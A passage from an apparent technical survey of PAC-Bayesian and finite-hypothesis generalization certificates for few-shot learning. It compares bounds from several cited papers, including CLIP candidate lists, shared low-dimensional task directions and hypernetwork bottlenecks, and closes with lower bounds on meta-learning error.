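$$L(Q,D)\le\frac{1}{1-e^{-b}}\Big[1-\exp\Big(-b\,\hat L(Q,S)-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta}{m}\Big)\Big].$$

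Choosing $b$ on separate validation tasks keeps the bound valid, because the bound is not computed from those tasks. However, the value with the best accuracy may give a poor bound. Choosing the $b$ that gives the lowest bound on the sample itself makes the guarantee invalid. To fix this, the developer can try, for example, 20 values and replace $\delta$ with $\delta/20$. This adds 3.0 to the numerator, or 0.04 per example with 80 examples and 0.60 with five.

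Replacing a distribution with a single network causes a larger problem, because the divergence of a single point from a Gaussian is infinite. One solution is to draw a network from the posterior once and keep it. *Generalization Bounds via Meta-Learned Model Representations* (Leblanc, Bazinet and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound for this case. It doubles the divergence term in the paper's bound for the average over the posterior and, at 95% confidence, adds another 8.1 to the numerator. The numerator is divided by the sample size, so the extra 8.1 is negligible with 2,000 examples but comes to 1.6 with five. The other solution is to restrict the learner to a finite list of networks, so that choosing one adds only a finite term to the bound.

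### The best case with 30 examples

Foong and colleagues tested how tight a certificate for one task can be if the developer optimizes everything for tightness. Their tasks were synthetic two-class problems with a single input and 30 or 60 examples. Using 80,000 training tasks, they learned an embedding, a prior and a rule for computing the posterior. In one version they also learned the form of the bound. They then computed certificates at 90% confidence on 1,024 new tasks.

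The alternative was to adapt on some of the examples and test on the others. Two common bounds turn the test result into a certificate: the binomial tail bound, which uses the exact probability of seeing so few errors, and the Chernoff bound, which approximates that probability. With one error in 18 test examples, the binomial tail bound limits the error rate to 20% and the Chernoff bound limits it to 24%.

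The best PAC-Bayesian certificates were slightly tighter than any from the Chernoff bound. They used 40% of the examples to adjust the prior and the rest to compute the bound, while the posterior could depend on all of them. The binomial tail bound gave the tightest certificates overall, with 40% of the examples for adaptation and 60% for testing. Yet the predictors behind those certificates had roughly twice the actual error of the PAC-Bayesian ones, because they had adapted on fewer examples. A developer who chose the training method with the lower certificate would have deployed the worse predictor. (Foong and colleagues compared several splits without including the cost of choosing among them, so the best values are slightly too low to be strict guarantees.)

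They also proved a limit on the usual proof technique. It compares observed and true error through a convex function, and different functions give different bounds, including those of Maurer and Catoni. No choice of function can give a lower limit than the formula

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L(Q,S)\,\big\|\,L(Q,D)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta}{m},$$

which is Maurer's bound without the term $\ln(2\sqrt m)$. Foong and colleagues left open whether the formula is a valid bound for every posterior, but it is valid for a single choice from a finite list. In the earlier calculation with five examples and 120 perfect predictors, it lowers the limit from 84% to 79%, just below the 80% error of guessing.

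The same example shows how loose such bounds are, because we can calculate its true error. If the five support examples are independent draws, as the theorems assume, an average of 1.6 of the five classes have no example. When $j\geq1$ classes are missing, the learner has to guess how to number them and gets one right on average, so its expected error is $(j-1)/5$. Averaged over possible samples, the error is 13.5%. With unlimited tasks, the sharpest transfer-risk bound is 57%. A real one-shot episode has one photograph of every class, so this learner would make no errors.

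### Choosing from a finite list

The simplest certificate for one task is the Hoeffding bound for a learner that picks one of $M$ candidates fixed in advance. As in Alquier's example with 100 classifiers, the true error exceeds the observed error by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With 100 candidates and 95% confidence, this gap is 0.49 at 16 examples and 0.22 at 80. If the chosen candidate makes no errors, the binomial tail bound limits its true error to 38% at 16 examples and 9% at 80. A longer list is more likely to contain a good candidate, but going from 100 to 20,000 candidates raises the gap at 80 examples from 0.22 to 0.28, so the longer list gives a better bound only if it reduces the observed error by more than about seven percentage points.

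Rezk, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Model Diffusion for Certifiable Few-shot Transfer Learning*, use earlier tasks to fill the list. Their paper appeared at ICML 2026 as *Weight-Space Learning for Certifiable Few-shot Transfer Learning*. They start with CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text, and adapt it by learning 1,024 numbers that act as extra words in its text input. They fit these numbers separately to each of 10,000 training tasks per dataset. They then train a diffusion model, a generator that starts from random noise, to produce similar sets of numbers. They draw 20,000 candidates from it and fix them as the list. For a new task, the learner tries every candidate on the support set and keeps the best.

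The table gives their results for 5-way 16-shot tasks, which have 80 examples. The last column is a certificate for CLIP without any adaptation.

| Dataset | Median bound | Error | Error after ordinary fine-tuning | Bound for unadapted CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.36 | 11.6% | 9.7% | 0.30 |
| Textures | 0.42 | 18.5% | 12.1% | 0.53 |
| Aircraft | 0.61 | 38.6% | 34.4% | 0.71 |
| Flowers | 0.40 | 15.1% | 4.1% | 0.43 |

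Nearly all the bounds for the certifiable method are below the 80% error of guessing. The method picks one of 20,000 candidates, a choice that takes about 14 bits to describe. Ordinary fine-tuning has 1,024 numbers to describe, and even at one bit each, its bounds exceed 2.5, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. However, fine-tuning is more accurate on every dataset, and on flowers the certifiable method makes almost four times as many errors as fine-tuning does.

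Unadapted CLIP is a stronger competitor than it appears from the published figures. Rezk and colleagues cite the binomial tail bound for the last column, but applying that bound to the accuracies they list gives lower values at 95% confidence: 0.25 for birds, 0.42 for textures, 0.62 for aircraft and 0.27 for flowers. It would also reduce their own bound for birds from 0.36 to about 0.29, which is still above the 0.25 for unadapted CLIP. On birds, trying 20,000 candidates therefore lowers the actual error but raises the bound on it.

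The method also works for language models. Each task was to adapt Flan-T5 to one user's history, with 10,000 candidates and a sample size that varied by user. For movie tagging, the median bound was 80% and the actual error was 36%. The certificates were non-vacuous for 65% of users in movie tagging but only 15% in product ratings.

With fewer image examples, the gap for 20,000 candidates grows from 0.57 at four shots to 0.80 at two and 1.14 at one. At one or two shots, even a candidate that makes no errors therefore can't get a certificate better than guessing. With 128 shots on another collection of birds, the bound came within six percentage points of the actual error. The candidates came from the first bird dataset, but the guarantee still holds because it only requires the developer to fix them before seeing the new task.

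### Short descriptions of large networks

A finite list can also contain all networks with a short description in some code. A description of $B$ bits corresponds to a prior weight of $2^{-B}$, so it adds $B\ln2$ to the numerator of the bound. For the bound to guarantee an error below 80% at 95% confidence, a predictor with no observed errors can have a description of at most 7 bits with five examples and 181 bits with eighty. Specifying which number labels each of five classes already takes 6.9 bits.

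Zakerinia, Ghobadi and Lampert (2025), in *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning*, use many tasks to shorten the descriptions. The weights of the network for task $j$ are

$$\theta_j=\theta_0+Q\alpha_j,$$

where $\theta_0$ is a random starting point, the matrix $Q$ contains a few directions that all tasks share, and $\alpha_j$ contains the task's own coefficients. (This $Q$ is not a posterior.) Each shared direction is itself a combination of random directions, so it takes few numbers to specify.

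The network for the 30 shuffled-pixel tasks has 21,840 weights. Reaching the target accuracy took 400 trainable parameters per task when the tasks were trained separately, but 950 in total, or about 32 per task, when they were trained together. To compute the bound, the researchers round these parameters to a small set of values and compress them.

With $n$ tasks of $m$ examples each, a shared description of $B_0$ bits and $B_1$ further bits for all the tasks' coefficients, the average true error exceeds the average training error by at most

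$$\sqrt{\frac{(B_0+B_1)\ln2+\ln\frac1\delta}{2nm}}.$$

The table uses the kl version of this bound for joint training. The last two columns give bounds for one new task, learned either from scratch or using the shared directions. The networks for the two CIFAR datasets are pretrained and have about 5.5 million weights.

| Tasks | Examples per task | Training error, joint | Bound, separate training | Bound, joint training | New task, from scratch | New task, shared directions |
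|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, shuffled pixels | 2,000 | 0.101 | 0.612 | 0.196 | 0.604 | 0.151 |
| MNIST, shuffled labels | 2,000 | 0.066 | 0.576 | 0.350 | 0.581 | 0.497 |
| split-CIFAR10 | 1,248 | 0.106 | 0.660 | 0.280 | 0.700 | 0.283 |
| split-CIFAR100 | 1,250 | 0.274 | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.911 | 0.606 |

All these bounds are non-vacuous. Zakerinia, Ghobadi and Lampert report training errors but no test errors, so the true gap is unknown. The shared directions help least with shuffled labels, where every task needs a new output layer. The shared directions add nothing to the description for a new task, because the developer fixed them earlier.

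With shuffled pixels, the 30 tasks' own coefficients take 508 bits in total, or 17 per task. If a new task needed only 17 bits and its predictor made no errors on the sample, the bound on its error rate would be 17% with 80 examples but 95% with five. The experiments do not include tasks with so few examples.

Pretrained networks offer the same advantage on a larger scale, as long as pretraining did not include the task's examples. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) measures only the complexity of the changes to a fixed pretrained model. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) leaves the network unchanged and classifies each image by comparing its embedding with those of labelled images. Its bound on the error is 1.4% for CIFAR-10 and 12.1% for CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a network with 1.1 billion weights gets nearly the same bound as one with 304 million.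 These results show that a good embedding adds little to the bound, but the datasets are large, so they don't show what error could be guaranteed from five examples.

### Passing the task through a bottleneck

Leblanc and colleagues make the description short by design. They train a hypernetwork, which reads a task's examples and produces the weights of another network. The hypernetwork's first part reduces the examples to a bottleneck, which can be a short list of numbers, a few of the examples, or both. The second part produces the weights using only the bottleneck.

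If the bottleneck is a list of numbers $\mu$, the divergence is $\|\mu\|^2/2$, however many weights the final network has. Each number lies between −1 and 1, so it adds at most one half to the divergence. If the bottleneck consists of $c$ of the task's $m$ examples and a message of $b$ bits, the price is

$$\ln\binom mc+b\ln2,$$

and the bound uses the errors on the other $m-c$ examples. Choosing three examples out of 80 has a price of 11.3. With five examples, choosing three would leave only two for measuring the error.

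The training objective is separate from the certificate. The hypernetwork adapts on a support set, and training minimizes the error on a query set without a divergence penalty, so only the bottleneck keeps the certificate small.

In one experiment, hypernetworks were trained on ten versions of MNIST with swapped pixels, each with 60,000 examples, and tested on 20 tasks with 2,000 examples each. They had tighter bounds than earlier PAC-Bayesian methods, but they did no better than a control that produced the same predictor for every task. The tighter bounds therefore did not show that the hypernetworks had learned to adapt.

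Another experiment used pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR100, where no single predictor could work for all tasks. The test tasks had at most 2,000 examples for MNIST and 200 for CIFAR100. The earlier methods had competitive test errors, but their bounds were uninformative because their posteriors had to move far from the prior. Most of the hypernetworks had competitive errors and informative bounds.

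A developer may not need to deploy the certifiable model at all. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, certify an ordinary network $f$ through a simpler model $h$ that has a good bound. The triangle inequality used earlier for domain adaptation gives

$$L(f,D)\le L(h,D)+\Pr(f\ne h).$$

Estimating the disagreement takes only unlabelled inputs. Suppose $h$ has an error bound of 36%, and a fine-tuned network disagrees with $h$ on 10% of 1,000 fresh inputs. Adding these two figures and 4 percentage points for sampling error gives a bound of 50% on the fine-tuned network's error. This is well above the likely error, but far tighter than a bound of 255%. The developer can then choose the training method for its accuracy and compute the bound afterwards.

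### What the certificates imply for matched training

None of these experiments compares matched with unmatched training. Foong and colleagues always used the same number of examples in training and testing. Leblanc and colleagues' pixel experiment used 30 times as many examples in training tasks as in test tasks. Their encoder averages over a task's examples, so it has no direct information about how many there are. It may therefore have the same weakness as a learner with a fixed multiplier, but Leblanc and colleagues did not test this.

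Rezk and colleagues come closest to such a test. They fitted all their training solutions on 16-shot tasks, then used the same 20,000 candidates for tasks with one to sixteen shots. With one shot, their accuracy averaged 73.2% over the four datasets, compared with 72.1% for ordinary fine-tuning and 69.9% for unadapted CLIP. Solutions from larger training samples were evidently useful for one-shot tasks. But the experiment can't show whether matching the number of training shots to deployment would have been better, because it had no second list of candidates, either built from one-shot tasks or chosen so that one example per class is enough to pick well.

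The certificates also hold for any prior or list that the developer fixed before seeing the task, whether it came from tasks with five examples or 5,000, so they include no penalty for a mismatch in size. The penalty $\Delta_\lambda$ of Ding and colleagues applies only when a developer uses training tasks of one size to predict the average error on future tasks of another size. For a single task, a mismatch matters only if it raises the observed error or the divergence, both of which the developer can measure.

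### Lower bounds

Upper bounds on two methods' errors cannot show which error is lower. A proof that matched training is better requires an upper bound on its error that is below a lower bound on the alternative's error.

*Theoretical bounds on estimation error for meta-learning* (2020) derives lower bounds on the error of every meta-learner, which show when a problem is too hard for any training method to solve. In the one-number illustration, if the task means and the noise both follow bell curves, no learner can have an expected squared error below $4/(k+4)$ with $k$ examples. For one example this is 0.80, which matched training achieves. But the learner that carries over a ratio also reaches 0.80 after training with 25 examples per task. Because the bound is the same for all learners, it can't be used to choose between two training methods.

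That requires a lower bound for a particular method, or better, an exact formula. For the learner with a fixed multiplier $c$, the error above the minimum is

$$\Big(1+\frac4k\Big)\Big(c-\frac{k}{k+4}\Big)^2 .$$

It is 2.19 after training with 25 examples and deploying with one, and 0.51 after training with one and deploying with 25. These values are the actual penalty for the mismatch, and the same calculation works for the one-layer transformer of Li and colleagues. The sources discussed here give no comparable formula for a deep network.

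For such networks, a developer can test the two training methods on the same held-out tasks. The difference between their errors on a task lies between −1 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality 1,000 independent tasks determine the average difference to within 8.6 percentage points at 95% confidence. Cao and colleagues found that the errors from training with one shot and with ten differed by 8.9 points in one-shot tests and by 3.6 points in ten-shot tests. The 1,000 tasks would be enough to confirm a difference of 8.9 points, but not one of 3.6. But independent tasks are scarce. The 20 test classes of miniImageNet form only four five-way tasks that share no classes, so a guarantee from 1,000 random episodes covers only further episodes with those 20 classes.
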